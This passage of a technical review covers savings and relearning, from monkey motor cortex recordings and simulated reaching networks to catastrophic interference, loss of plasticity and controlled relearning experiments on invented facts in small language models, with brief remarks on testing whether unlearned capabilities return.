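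| Disturbance observer | Relearning starts ahead, because some of the estimate remains | No savings from the core equations; the modeller can add re-aiming or a larger $K$ | Savings, slower learning of the opposite perturbation, spontaneous recovery | Control switches when the cursor or the instructions change; separate contexts need separate observers |

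## Motor cortex recordings and simulated reaching networks

Models of motor memory disagree about what is left after a washout. Behaviour can't settle the question, because by then it is back to normal whichever model is right. Recordings from monkeys show that motor cortex activity does not fully return to normal when the hand's movements do. In simulated networks, researchers can also alter the leftover activity and see how that affects relearning.

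### A shift that outlasts washout

In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O’Shea and colleagues (2022) recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys that reached for targets while holding a robotic handle. On each trial, the monkey saw the target but had to wait for a signal before moving. Activity during this wait, called *preparatory activity*, sets up the movement that follows. The monkeys first reached to 12 targets with no force applied by the handle, then learned a curl field at one of them, then had a washout of several hundred reaches.

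Researchers often describe the activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Activity along some directions in this space predicted how the hand would push at the start of the reach. Learning changed the activity along these directions for the trained target and its neighbours, as if the monkey was preparing to push against the field.

Sun and colleagues also found what they call a *uniform shift*, a change in activity at right angles to these directions. The activity moved by a similar amount for all 12 targets, even those so far from the trained one that the monkeys' reaches to them had not changed. The shift did not appear when the robot gave random pushes that the monkeys couldn't learn to predict, and changes in speed, posture or muscle activity did not explain it.

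During washout, the activity that predicted force gradually went back to its earlier state, but most of the uniform shift remained. The activity also moved in a new direction, so washout added a change as well as partly reversing the first one. When the field returned in the same session, the monkeys relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

Opposite fields at the same target produced shifts in nearly opposite directions, while fields at targets 90° apart produced shifts roughly at right angles. These directions seem to be related to interference. When monkeys practised opposite fields in mixed order at targets 30° apart, the two shifts partly opposed each other, and the monkeys needed more than 400 trials to learn either field, compared with fewer than 200 when they learned one alone. They couldn't learn opposite fields in mixed order at the same target.

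However, Sun and colleagues found no uniform shift when the monkeys learned a rotated cursor. Most human experiments on savings used rotations, so it is unclear how much of their results the shift can explain.

### A trace of a new brain–computer interface map

Nobody knows exactly how activity in the motor cortex moves the arm, so it is hard to tell whether leftover activity there would help with the learned task. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, avoided this problem with a brain–computer interface. Three monkeys moved a cursor with brain activity while their arms stayed still. A computer reduced the activity of about 90 neural units to ten values, then used a rule called a *map* to convert these into the cursor's velocity.

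In each of 43 sessions, the monkey used a familiar map, learned a new one over several hundred trials and then returned to the familiar one. The researchers had designed both maps, so they could calculate how the activity recorded under the familiar map would have moved the cursor under the new one.

After the monkeys had learned the new map, the activity they produced under the familiar map was, on average, better suited to the new map than it had been before learning. Losey and colleagues call this improvement a *memory trace*. They measured it for each of the eight targets in every session and found one in 218 of 344 cases. The trace tended to be larger where the monkey had learned more. In the monkey that generally learned least, the trace did not differ reliably from zero.

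The trace lasted until the end of the longest blocks with the familiar map, and it did not seem to impair performance. The monkeys were usually a little slower with the familiar map than they had been at the start of the session, but the trace was at least as large for the targets where they had fully recovered their speed.

Losey and colleagues never brought the new map back, so they did not test for savings. They suggest that the trace could let a monkey start relearning from a better position, but their data can't show whether the monkey would also improve faster from there.

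### How spare dimensions can hold a trace

A monkey can keep a trace of the new map without losing skill with the familiar one because many patterns of activity move the cursor in the same way. The computer used ten values to set only two, the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. Changes in activity that cancel out under the familiar map can still affect the cursor under the new one.

A simplified example has two neurons and a cursor that moves along a line. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the activity of the neurons relative to their averages. The familiar map sets the cursor's speed to $a_1$, and the new map sets it to $a_2 - a_1$. The correct speed is 1 under both maps. Suppose learning always makes the smallest change in activity that removes the error.

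| Stage | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Speed under familiar map | Speed under new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| After learning the new map | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After returning to the familiar map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After relearning the new map | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Learning the new map changes the activity of both neurons. When the familiar map returns, only the first neuron affects the cursor, so only that neuron has to change back. The second neuron keeps its new activity even though performance is perfect again, so relearning the new map starts with an error of 1, down from 2 the first time.

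More practice with the familiar map would not remove this trace, because there is no error left to correct. The trace would disappear only if the activity decayed or drifted. A brain with only the first neuron could not keep a trace, because performing well with the familiar map would require that neuron's activity to be 1. Spare dimensions could therefore help explain why Hadjiosif and colleagues still found savings after 800 washout movements, which the two-process model can't explain.

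The monkeys' activity is consistent with this explanation in two ways. The trace lay mostly in directions that had no effect on the cursor under the familiar map. The activity also took a different path during washout than during learning, as in the example, where learning changes both neurons and washout changes only one.

The example does not explain every kind of savings. If each trial removes a fixed fraction of the error, relearning starts with a smaller error but proceeds at the same rate as before. In a network with several layers, however, the effect of changing one connection depends on the strength of others, so leftover changes could also make learning itself faster.

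### Brain imaging of savings in people

Researchers have to use much coarser measurements in people. In *Savings in visuomotor learning are associated with connectivity changes*, Struber, Lamalle and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 24 adults who used a joystick to move a cursor. The participants practised with a 60° rotation for 196 trials on each of two successive days. The researchers included no washout in between because they wanted savings to be as large as possible.

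People started with about the same error on both days but learned faster on the second. In a model with a single learning process, the average learning rate roughly doubled, from 0.05 to 0.11. *Functional connectivity*, here meaning how closely two regions' responses to errors rose and fell together, changed between the days, but the overall level of brain activity did not.

Two of these changes correlated with savings. People whose learning rate increased more tended to have a larger increase in connectivity between the right cerebellum and the left thalamus, a relay between the cerebellum and the cortex ($r = 0.46$). They also tended to have a larger increase between the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, and a region of the cingulate cortex that responds to errors ($r = 0.64$).

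These results are tentative. The correlations were not significant when Struber and colleagues measured savings by the slow part of the two-process model. Scans taken at rest showed no changes related to savings either. They estimate that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 people. A 60° rotation also encourages deliberate aiming, so the experiment can't show which kind of learning sped up.

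The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because Struber and colleagues measured connectivity while people were relearning. Better communication between these regions may have helped people learn faster, but faster learners also experienced a different series of errors, which could have changed the measured connectivity.

The monkey recordings have a similar limitation. Sun and colleagues found that monkeys needed fewer trials when their preparatory activity had to shift less, but this correlation came from five sessions in which the researchers could follow the same neurons. The memory might also be stored elsewhere, for example in the cerebellum, and the motor cortex might only reflect it. To find out whether the leftover activity contributes to savings, researchers need to change it and then observe relearning.

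### Forty networks and a simulated arm

Such a test is straightforward in a simulation, though not yet feasible in a brain. In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 artificial networks to control a simulated arm with a shoulder, an elbow and six muscles. Each network had 128 *recurrent* units, which pass their activity back to one another, so the network's state at one moment influences its state at the next.

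Every 10 milliseconds, the network received the position of the target, a signal showing whether to move, and slightly delayed information about the hand and muscles. It then produced a command for each muscle. No input showed whether a force field was on.

The networks first learned ordinary reaching between random points, over 20,000 batches of 32 simulated reaches. After this, Shahbazi and colleagues allowed only the connections between the recurrent units to change. The networks then went through the same phases as people in a savings experiment:

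| Phase | Force on the hand | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 10,000 |
| First learning | Clockwise curl field | 3,200 |
| Washout | None | 10,000 |
| Relearning | Clockwise curl field | 3,200 |

After each batch, the training program adjusted the connections to reduce the error, which was mainly the distance between the hand and its target. The learning-rate setting stayed the same throughout, so the program could not become more sensitive to familiar errors the way the learner does in the model by Herzfeld and colleagues. Any savings therefore had to come from the connections.

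By the end of washout, the networks' reaches were almost as straight as at baseline, differing by 0.1 mm. When the force returned, their reaches bent less than on the first encounter, even before any new training, and the networks then adapted faster. Both effects were highly significant across the 40 networks.

Shahbazi and colleagues then tested whether experience with any force field would have the same effect. They trained networks in a counterclockwise field, gave them a washout and then introduced the clockwise field. These networks showed no savings, and their first reaches in the clockwise field bent more than those of networks that had never trained in a force field. The savings in the main experiment therefore probably did not come from a general improvement, such as a stiffer arm, which would have helped against either field.

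In the experiments by Herzfeld and colleagues, learning one rotation could speed up people's learning of the opposite rotation. The simulated networks seem to lack whatever produced that benefit.

The opposite field is also an imperfect control, because interference from it could have hidden a general benefit of extra training. A useful second control would be a group of networks trained for just as long without any force before the clockwise field was introduced.

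Larger networks were more likely to show savings. Shahbazi and colleagues counted any improvement as savings, however small, so about half of the networks would show savings by chance. About 80% of networks with 256 units showed savings, but the proportion could fall almost to chance in networks with fewer than 32. This fits the idea that savings depend on spare dimensions. But larger networks also have many more connections and may learn differently for other reasons, so comparing networks by size doesn't isolate the effect of spare dimensions.

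### Changing the leftover activity

The networks' preparatory activity resembled that of the monkeys. The force-predicting part changed during learning and returned almost completely to normal during washout. A uniform shift also appeared, and some of it remained after washout.

Shahbazi and colleagues tested whether this remainder mattered by altering the units' activity for a single 10-millisecond step shortly before the signal to move. They pushed the activity either further along the uniform shift or back against it, using two strengths in each direction. They did this just after the force field returned, before the networks trained on it again.

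Pushing the activity along the shift made the reaches straighter, which increased the savings. Pushing against it made the reaches more curved, and a strong enough push eliminated the savings. The muscle commands barely changed before the movement, so the push did not work by moving or tensing the arm in advance.

This is better evidence of a causal role than any of the recordings provide. However, Shahbazi and colleagues measured only the size of the first error after the force returned, so the test shows that the leftover activity can make that error smaller, but not that it speeds up subsequent learning. Pushes of the same strength in random directions would help show how specific the effect is to the uniform shift.

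In another simulation study, *Neural signatures of motor memories emerge in neural network models*, Chang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a version of the brain–computer interface task. Both the uniform shift and the memory trace appeared without any special mechanism to preserve old learning. But only the size of the memory trace, and not the uniform shift, was related to how well the networks performed when the new map returned.

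The reviewers of that work noted that the simulated task was close to the one Losey and colleagues used but quite different from a force-field task, which might explain why the uniform shift was unrelated to savings. They also asked for experiments that directly change the two kinds of leftover activity, since a correlation doesn't show causation in a simulation any more than it does in a brain.

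### Savings without a strategy or a context signal

The networks trained by Shahbazi and colleagues show savings with no deliberate strategy and no input that identifies the context, so neither is necessary for savings in general. A researcher who finds savings therefore can't infer from the learning curve alone that the learner remembered a strategy or recognised an old context.

The networks do get some information about the force, though, because the feedback changes once the force pushes the hand off course. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that these familiar errors may reactivate what remains of the earlier learning. This differs from Heald and colleagues' model of contextual inference because the networks keep only their connections from one reach to the next, with no estimate of the context.

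Context may still matter a lot in animals. Kim, Daie and Li (2025), in *A combinatorial neural code for long-term motor memory*, recorded activity in the motor cortex of mice over a large part of their lives, while the mice learned to lick in particular directions in different task contexts. The brain stored each learned action in combination with its context, which protected the stored action when the mice learned something new. An animal could both use context in this way and keep a memory trace in spare dimensions.

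The simulations are harder to reconcile with implicit recalibration in people, which usually gets weaker the second time. Shahbazi and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest that interference, or the interplay between strategy and implicit learning, may hide an underlying capacity for savings. The editors of *eLife* judged the evidence in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning* solid but wanted more discussion of when purely implicit mechanisms produce savings.

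The interference from normal reaches that Avraham and Ivry found could be part of the answer. People in their standard experiment had far more normal practice before relearning than before the first learning, whereas the networks had 10,000 batches before each. If normal practice also slows learning in networks, a much shorter baseline before the first learning should reduce their savings or even reverse them. Without that experiment, it is unclear whether the networks lack this interference or whether the equal amounts of practice cancelled its effect.

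The argument from spare dimensions applies more directly to language models than to people, because language models learn through the same kind of weight update as the simulated networks. They also have far more weights, and so have ample room for internal representations that outlast a change in behaviour. Only experiments on the models themselves can show whether a particular kind of training preserves those representations.

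## Forgetting and relearning in small neural networks

Researchers tested artificial networks for savings decades before anyone fine-tuned a large language model. In the 1980s, psychologists built small networks as models of human memory and found that the networks forgot far more than people do. But even when a network gave almost no correct answers on old material, it could still relearn that material faster than it learned new material. For the simplest of these networks, researchers can also calculate exactly how much old learning some retraining should bring back. Later experiments found that long training can instead make it harder for larger networks to learn new material.

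### Catastrophic interference and the relearning test

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described a network that learned to add single digits. It had 28 input units for the problem, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units for the answer. It first learned the "ones", such as 1 + 3 or 7 + 1, until it made no mistakes. Then it learned the "twos", with no further practice on the ones. One pass through the twos reduced its accuracy on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second reduced it to 30%.

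McCloskey and Cohen called this *catastrophic interference*. It is an extreme form of retrograde interference that happens because the network stores all its answers in the same weights, so an update that improves the answer to 2 + 5 also changes the answer to 1 + 5. Ratcliff found the same problem in other networks and tasks, according to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning motor tasks also showed it under some conditions but not others, which suggested that motor memories can consolidate.

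Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and tested whether it had really lost the ones. They trained it on the 16 ones for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the whole set) and then on the twos. After five epochs of twos, it got only 2.8 of the ones right on average. Once it had finished the twos, they retrained it on a mixture of the ones and the "threes", which were new to it. Over the next 25 epochs, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. The two sets were equally easy for an untrained network, so the difference was savings from the earlier training on the ones.

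In the same experiment, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three epochs. The network did about as well on the threes during the first five epochs, so the fast rise alone doesn't show savings. The network had already learned a lot of addition and may have been quick to learn any new sum. Only the later gap between the ones and the threes shows that it had kept something specific to the ones.

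The threes serve the same purpose as a never-exposed model, but within a single network. Training on both sets of problems came after the same interfering training on the twos, so unequal washout can't explain the result. But this comparison misses any benefit that the earlier training gives to both sets.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also argued that strictly separating the problem sets had exaggerated the forgetting. When they phased new problems in and old ones out gradually, the network still got 91% of the old problems right 35 epochs after it had last practised them. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes another remedy, which Hetherington proposed later, of first training the network on a large body of similar items. Pretraining prepares a language model in a similar way.

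### Fast weights and the recovery of unrehearsed items

Retraining can also restore items that the network doesn't practise again. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection two weights and used their sum. The slow weight holds long-term knowledge, while the fast weight learns more quickly from the same error but decays, by 1% after each update in their simulation. Smith and colleagues later used much the same arrangement in their two-process model of adaptation.

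Hinton and Plaut first trained the network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, then on five new pairs, which disturbed its memory of the original 100. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much, even though the pairs were unrelated. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten pairs.

Learning the five new pairs had moved the weights away from values that worked for all 100 original pairs. Retraining on some of the original pairs moved the weights part of the way back, which also helped the rest. Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of this effect for a simpler network without a middle layer, after random changes to its weights. If each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a small correction for one pair gives another pair about a quarter of the benefit, on average. With 50 retrained pairs, each of the others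 therefore gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, where one unit is the improvement a pair gets from its own correction. Each retrained pair gains 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units. The unrehearsed pairs improve 94% as fast at the start, though they benefit less as retraining continues.

Ordinary weights also produce this recovery. The only difference with fast weights is that the recovery is temporary, because the newer learning returns when the fast weights decay. In the two-process model's spontaneous recovery, the older learning returns instead.

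Stone and colleagues called the recovery of unrehearsed items *free-lunch learning* and looked for it in people. In their 2001 experiment, people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and, after a period of forgetting, relearned some of them. Their memory for the other positions improved as well. (Stone and colleagues sometimes call this "spontaneous recovery", which is not the motor learning sense of the term.)

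Stone and Jupp (2008) acknowledge in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that the human evidence is mixed. Some studies found no such recovery, and showing people part of a list they have learned can make them recall less of the rest.

### How much comes back in a linear network

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that relearning some items should, on average, help the others in a linear network that has forgotten at random. The simplest case needs only a few steps. The network has $n$ weights, which form a vector $w$, and its output for an input $x$ is

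$$y = w \cdot x$$

Suppose the weights $w_0$ give the right answer for every item. Forgetting adds a random displacement $v$, so the weights become $w_0 + v$ and the error on an item is $v \cdot x$. If $v$ is equally likely to point in any direction, each of the $n$ dimensions contains on average $1/n$ of its squared length. The expected squared error is therefore

$$E_{\text{before}} = \frac{|v|^2\,|x|^2}{n}$$

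The network now relearns $k$ items with independent inputs. Each update adds a multiple of one of their input vectors to the weights, so the weights can move only within the $k$ dimensions that these vectors span. When the error on all $k$ items reaches zero, the part of the displacement $v$ in those dimensions is gone and the rest is unchanged. On average, the squared length of the displacement falls from $|v|^2$ to $|v|^2(1 - k/n)$.

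Another item whose input points in an unrelated random direction then has an expected squared error of

$$E_{\text{after}} = \frac{|v|^2\,|x|^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Relearning $k$ items in a network with $n$ weights multiplies the expected error on unrelated items by $1 - k/n$. In simulations by Stone and Jupp, a network with 100 weights relearned 50 items, and the error on the others fell by about half, as the formula predicts. Relearning also helps more reliably in larger networks. In a network with two weights, relearning one item helps the other only 68% of the time, but the probability approaches 100% as the network grows, if the numbers of relearned and unrehearsed items grow with it.

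This effect alone would be tiny in a language model. If a linear network had a billion weights and relearned a thousand unrelated facts, the expected error on other facts would fall by only one part in a million. So something other than random forgetting of unrelated items must be responsible when an unlearned language model recovers many held-out facts after training on a few.

### When forgetting has a direction

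The calculation is based on random forgetting. Stone and Jupp showed in 2008 that if all the weights instead shrink towards zero by the same proportion, the result reverses, and relearning some items worsens performance on the others on average.

Suppose shrinkage reduces an item's output from the correct value of 1 to 0.8, giving a squared error of 0.04. Relearning other items then shifts this output by, say, 0.1 up or down with equal probability, regardless of its correct value. The squared error becomes 0.01 or 0.09, so on average it rises to 0.05. After random displacement, the errors on all items come from the same displacement $v$, so correcting some of them also tends to correct the rest. *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* (Jupp and Stone, 2008) compares the two cases and finds that recovery is very likely in large networks after random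 displacement but very unlikely after shrinkage.

Directed forgetting can also make recovery much stronger. Suppose half of each input's squared length lies along a direction shared by all items, and half along a direction unique to that item. If forgetting moves the weights only along the shared direction, relearning a single item undoes half of that movement. This halves the error on each of the other items, so their squared error falls by 75%, however many weights the network has.

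Unlearning in a language model is also directed, since it targets particular answers. If it mostly suppresses something all the answers share, retraining on a few examples could bring back the rest. If it changes each fact separately, the same retraining may bring back very little. Recovery therefore depends on how much the changes to different facts overlap, which the factor $1 - k/n$ doesn't capture.

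The linear formula is also limited because it requires enough weights to fit all the items at once, and language models are not linear. Relearning some items can also help the others because the items resemble each other, as when practice on some sums teaches a network addition. An experimenter can check for this by training the forgetful network on new items of the same kind instead of old ones. Stone and Jupp proved that, on average, this helps the forgotten items no more than relearning old ones does. They had used a similar control with the scrambled keyboard.

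### Loss of plasticity

A network that has learned many things may become worse at learning anything new. This is called *loss of plasticity*, and it differs from catastrophic interference, in which new learning disrupts what the network learned before.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that neural networks can become worse at learning new tasks as they train on a long series of them. In each task, a network learned to distinguish a different pair of object types, such as cats and houses. The tasks were about equally difficult throughout. With standard training, networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse.

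They also trained a larger network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five kinds at a time. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped at first but became harmful after 40 kinds, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch. Earlier learning can therefore help or hinder later learning, depending on how much came before.

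A network's performance can collapse even when its task doesn't change. Dohare and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated ant-like robot walk. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the floor and the goal stayed the same. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive. Keeping the weights small often reduced the problem, as did *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a few little-used units to random starting values.

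In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual words. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell.

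The smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights began to get worse only after the seventh. The largest model at first improved by more than 1.5%, because its knowledge of other languages helped, but then it also began to decline. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so sudden switches between languages were not the only cause of the loss.

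Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but this duration grew more slowly than model size. If the trend continues, a model with a billion weights would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the models tested, and the observed declines were fairly small. None of the other measurements (inactive units, the size of the weights and the behaviour of the attention layers) consistently tracked the decline.

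### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned versions saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. They found no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

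The main cause seems to be greater sensitivity to changes in the weights. Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to small models with different amounts of pretraining, and the noise damaged the longer-trained models more. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Their explanation, which they prove for a simple linear network, is that pretraining adds ever weaker features. Each one improves the model a little but is also something later changes can disrupt, and eventually the damage outweighs the gain.

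Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as an example of loss of plasticity, but Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue almost the reverse in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They argue that overtrained models learn new things and forget old ones more readily. They attribute this to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model in a *sharp* region, where small changes to the weights can raise the error steeply.

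Other work supports a role for sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a training method designed to avoid sharp regions delayed the harm from longer pretraining in 60-million-weight models. Raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final period in which that rate is lowered also reduced forgetting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, can make a model more adaptable later even if it makes pretraining less successful.

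The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The Vietnamese test measures how fast a model learns new material, whereas Springer and colleagues mostly found damage to what the model already knew. But some of their models also did worse on the fine-tuning task itself, so forgetting doesn't explain all of the damage.

The amount of pretraining matters in relearning experiments because a model that is more sensitive to updates might regain an unlearned capability quickly without having kept any trace of it. The never-exposed model should therefore have had as much pretraining as the unlearned model, with the same learning-rate schedule.

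### General slowing or interference between opposites

Earlier training slows later learning in both loss of plasticity and anterograde interference, but the two have appeared under different conditions. In Sing and Smith's experiment, anterograde interference appeared after only 13 reaches. The image networks and language models usually lost plasticity only after long training, and on tasks that were not opposites of anything they had learned.

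A simple linear network shows why the starting point matters as well. Suppose it has learned to output 1 and must now output −1, and each update removes 10% of the remaining error. It needs 29 updates to bring the error below 0.1, compared with 22 for a network that starts at zero. The extra updates only bring its output back to zero, and from there it learns exactly as fast as the other network. Sing and Smith's participants, however, learned more slowly even from baseline. A linear network can reproduce that if each connection has a fast and a slow weight, but not if it has only one weight.

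An experimenter could separate interference from general loss of plasticity in a fine-tuned model by training it on the opposite of its earlier task and on an unrelated task of similar difficulty. If only the opposite task takes longer to learn than it does for a model without the earlier training, the cause is interference. If both tasks take longer by a similar amount, the model has probably lost plasticity.

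The unrelated task is also a useful check on unlearning. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that models that alternate between learning and unlearning can lose their ability to learn. Such a model might relearn a dangerous capability slowly because it learns everything slowly, even if much of the original knowledge remains.

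## Relearning in language models with controlled training histories

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't tell how long it would take to learn material it had never seen. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing the training material themselves. They teach a model invented facts, or train small models from scratch on an artificial grammar or a chosen pair of languages. They can then compare relearning with first-time learning.

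### A fact taught, withheld or replaced

A model that quickly relearns "Myrorak's element is zoridium" may have kept the fact, or it may just be familiar with the name Myrorak, the word zoridium or this kind of question. Zhou designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights.

Zhou invented 576 facts involving six relations, such as "element", with eight possible answers each. None of them was a fact the model would have guessed anyway. Zhou used 384 to work out the procedure and kept 192 for the confirmatory test. Each fact had one of three training histories:

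| History | Examples of what the model reads |
|---|---|
| Right answer | Myrorak's element is zoridium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |
| No answer | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. Dalooq's element is zoridium. |
| Competing answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |

Zhou swapped the facts' training histories between runs, so that each fact could be compared with itself under different histories. Once the model had learned at least 90% of this material, Zhou trained it on about 3,000 other invented facts without repeating the old ones. After 100 steps of this training, Zhou taught it each of the 192 facts again, in separate runs from the same starting weights, and tested it with questions worded differently from the training sentences.

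The main measure was the log-odds of the right answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of the eight possible ones, the log-odds are

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$L$ is measured in *nats*. A gain of one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Zhou measured the rise in $L$ after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 relearning updates and averaged the five gains.

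Facts with the right-answer history gained 0.177 nats more than facts with the no-answer history. The advantage was 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats in the three repetitions of the experiment, and reliably above zero in each. The effect is small and would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%.

Zhou also converted the advantage from nats into updates. Facts the model had never seen in any form typically took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach 90% probability. Having learned the fact before saved about 0.69 updates compared with the no-answer history, or roughly 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. This figure is less certain than the advantage in nats, because the never-seen facts were a separate set and one of the three repetitions was also compatible with no saving.

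The competing answer brought no benefit. In a second version of the experiment, which included all three histories, facts with a competing answer gained 0.002 nats less than facts with no answer, while facts with the right answer again gained 0.170 nats more. Practice with the question therefore doesn't seem to explain the savings. But that practice could have helped while the wrong answer interfered, so that the two effects cancelled out. Facts with a competing answer needed slightly more updates than those with no answer in all three repetitions, which hints at such interference, though the difference was clear in only one.

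### Partial forgetting

The model had only partly forgotten the facts when relearning began. The right-answer facts were still about 0.4 nats ahead of the no-answer facts, so their odds were about one and a half times as high. Zhou tried to make the model forget more, but the only method that nearly closed the gap also ruined the model's ability to predict text.

A head start could distort the comparison, since the gain from an update depends on the fact's starting level. Zhou therefore compared facts with similar starting levels, and the advantage remained, at 0.22 to 0.26 nats. The savings also depended little on how much the model had forgotten. They stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the intervening training, while the head start changed considerably.

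The head start shrank until around step 100, then grew back above 1 nat by step 250, although the model had not seen the old facts again. Zhou identifies this as a *stability gap*, a known effect in which an abrupt change of training material disrupts earlier learning, which then partly returns. It resembles spontaneous recovery, but in people spontaneous recovery appears when errors stop, whereas this model was still making errors and learning from them.

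These results all come from one fairly small model and arbitrary facts that it could learn in about four updates. A broad skill takes much longer to learn, which leaves more room for savings when it is relearned.

### Facts that a model stores but does not express

A model that gets every question about a fact wrong may still have kept some of it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, 20 invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model learned each fact either from the same statement repeated in two formats or from 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

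After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught models one fact followed by ten others, choosing repeated statements or varied examples separately for each stage. Memory of the first fact depended on how the models learned the interfering facts. Varied examples for the ten later facts improved it by about 38 percentage points, but varied examples for the first fact made no clear difference.

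In the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. For these cases, O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating the fact. Learning the fact had raised this probability, and after all the later training, a median of 69% of the increase (measured in log-probability) remained. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained something from a fact the model had learned later. The newer facts seem to have displaced the old one in the model's answers without erasing it, much like the competition between old and new tapping sequences that Gabitov and colleagues proposed.

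The retained probability is only indirect evidence, because learning 19 other invented facts in the same format might make any sentence of this kind more probable, even one the model had never seen. Zhou's measure largely avoids this problem by comparing the right answer only with the other possible answers. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't test relearning, so it is unclear whether whatever the model retained would have let it relearn the facts in fewer updates. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may explain some of the extra forgetting.

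### Fast suppression and slow drift in an artificial grammar

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's outputs and internal representations separately as it forgot. They used an artificial grammar so they would know every rule the model could learn. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which splits into two. Each of these splits again, until after four levels there are 16 tokens. Every symbol can split into any of six pairs, which work like six ways of saying the same thing.

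The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar. They then fine-tuned these models on sequences that used only three of the six alternatives for each symbol. The other three, the "deleted" rules, no longer appeared, but nothing penalised them.

The share of deleted rules in the models' output soon fell from about half to almost zero, first at the bottom level and last at the top. The time this took grew with the level $\ell$ and the number of alternatives kept, $m$, roughly as $m^{\ell/2}$, so with three alternatives left, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the weaker statistical link between a token and the symbols further above it, but their derivation strictly applies only to the bottom level.

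The models could still interpret the deleted rules, much as someone who has stopped saying "sofa" still understands the word. When Luo and colleagues replaced part of a sequence with a deleted synonym, the model's internal activity hardly changed, and the model could still predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two-process model of motor learning also combines fast suppression with a slower loss, but it needs two parts with different learning rates, whereas here both changes happen in the same weights at a single learning rate.

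### How the learning rate sets the two timescales

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the weights move. They trained their models with Adam, a widely used procedure that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient (the slope that determines which way to adjust the weight). Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whatever the gradient's size.

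While the model is learning to avoid the deleted rules, the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction. After $t$ steps the weight has moved a distance $\eta t$, so the number of steps it needs to move a distance $d$ is

$$t_{\text{fast}} = \frac{d}{\eta}$$

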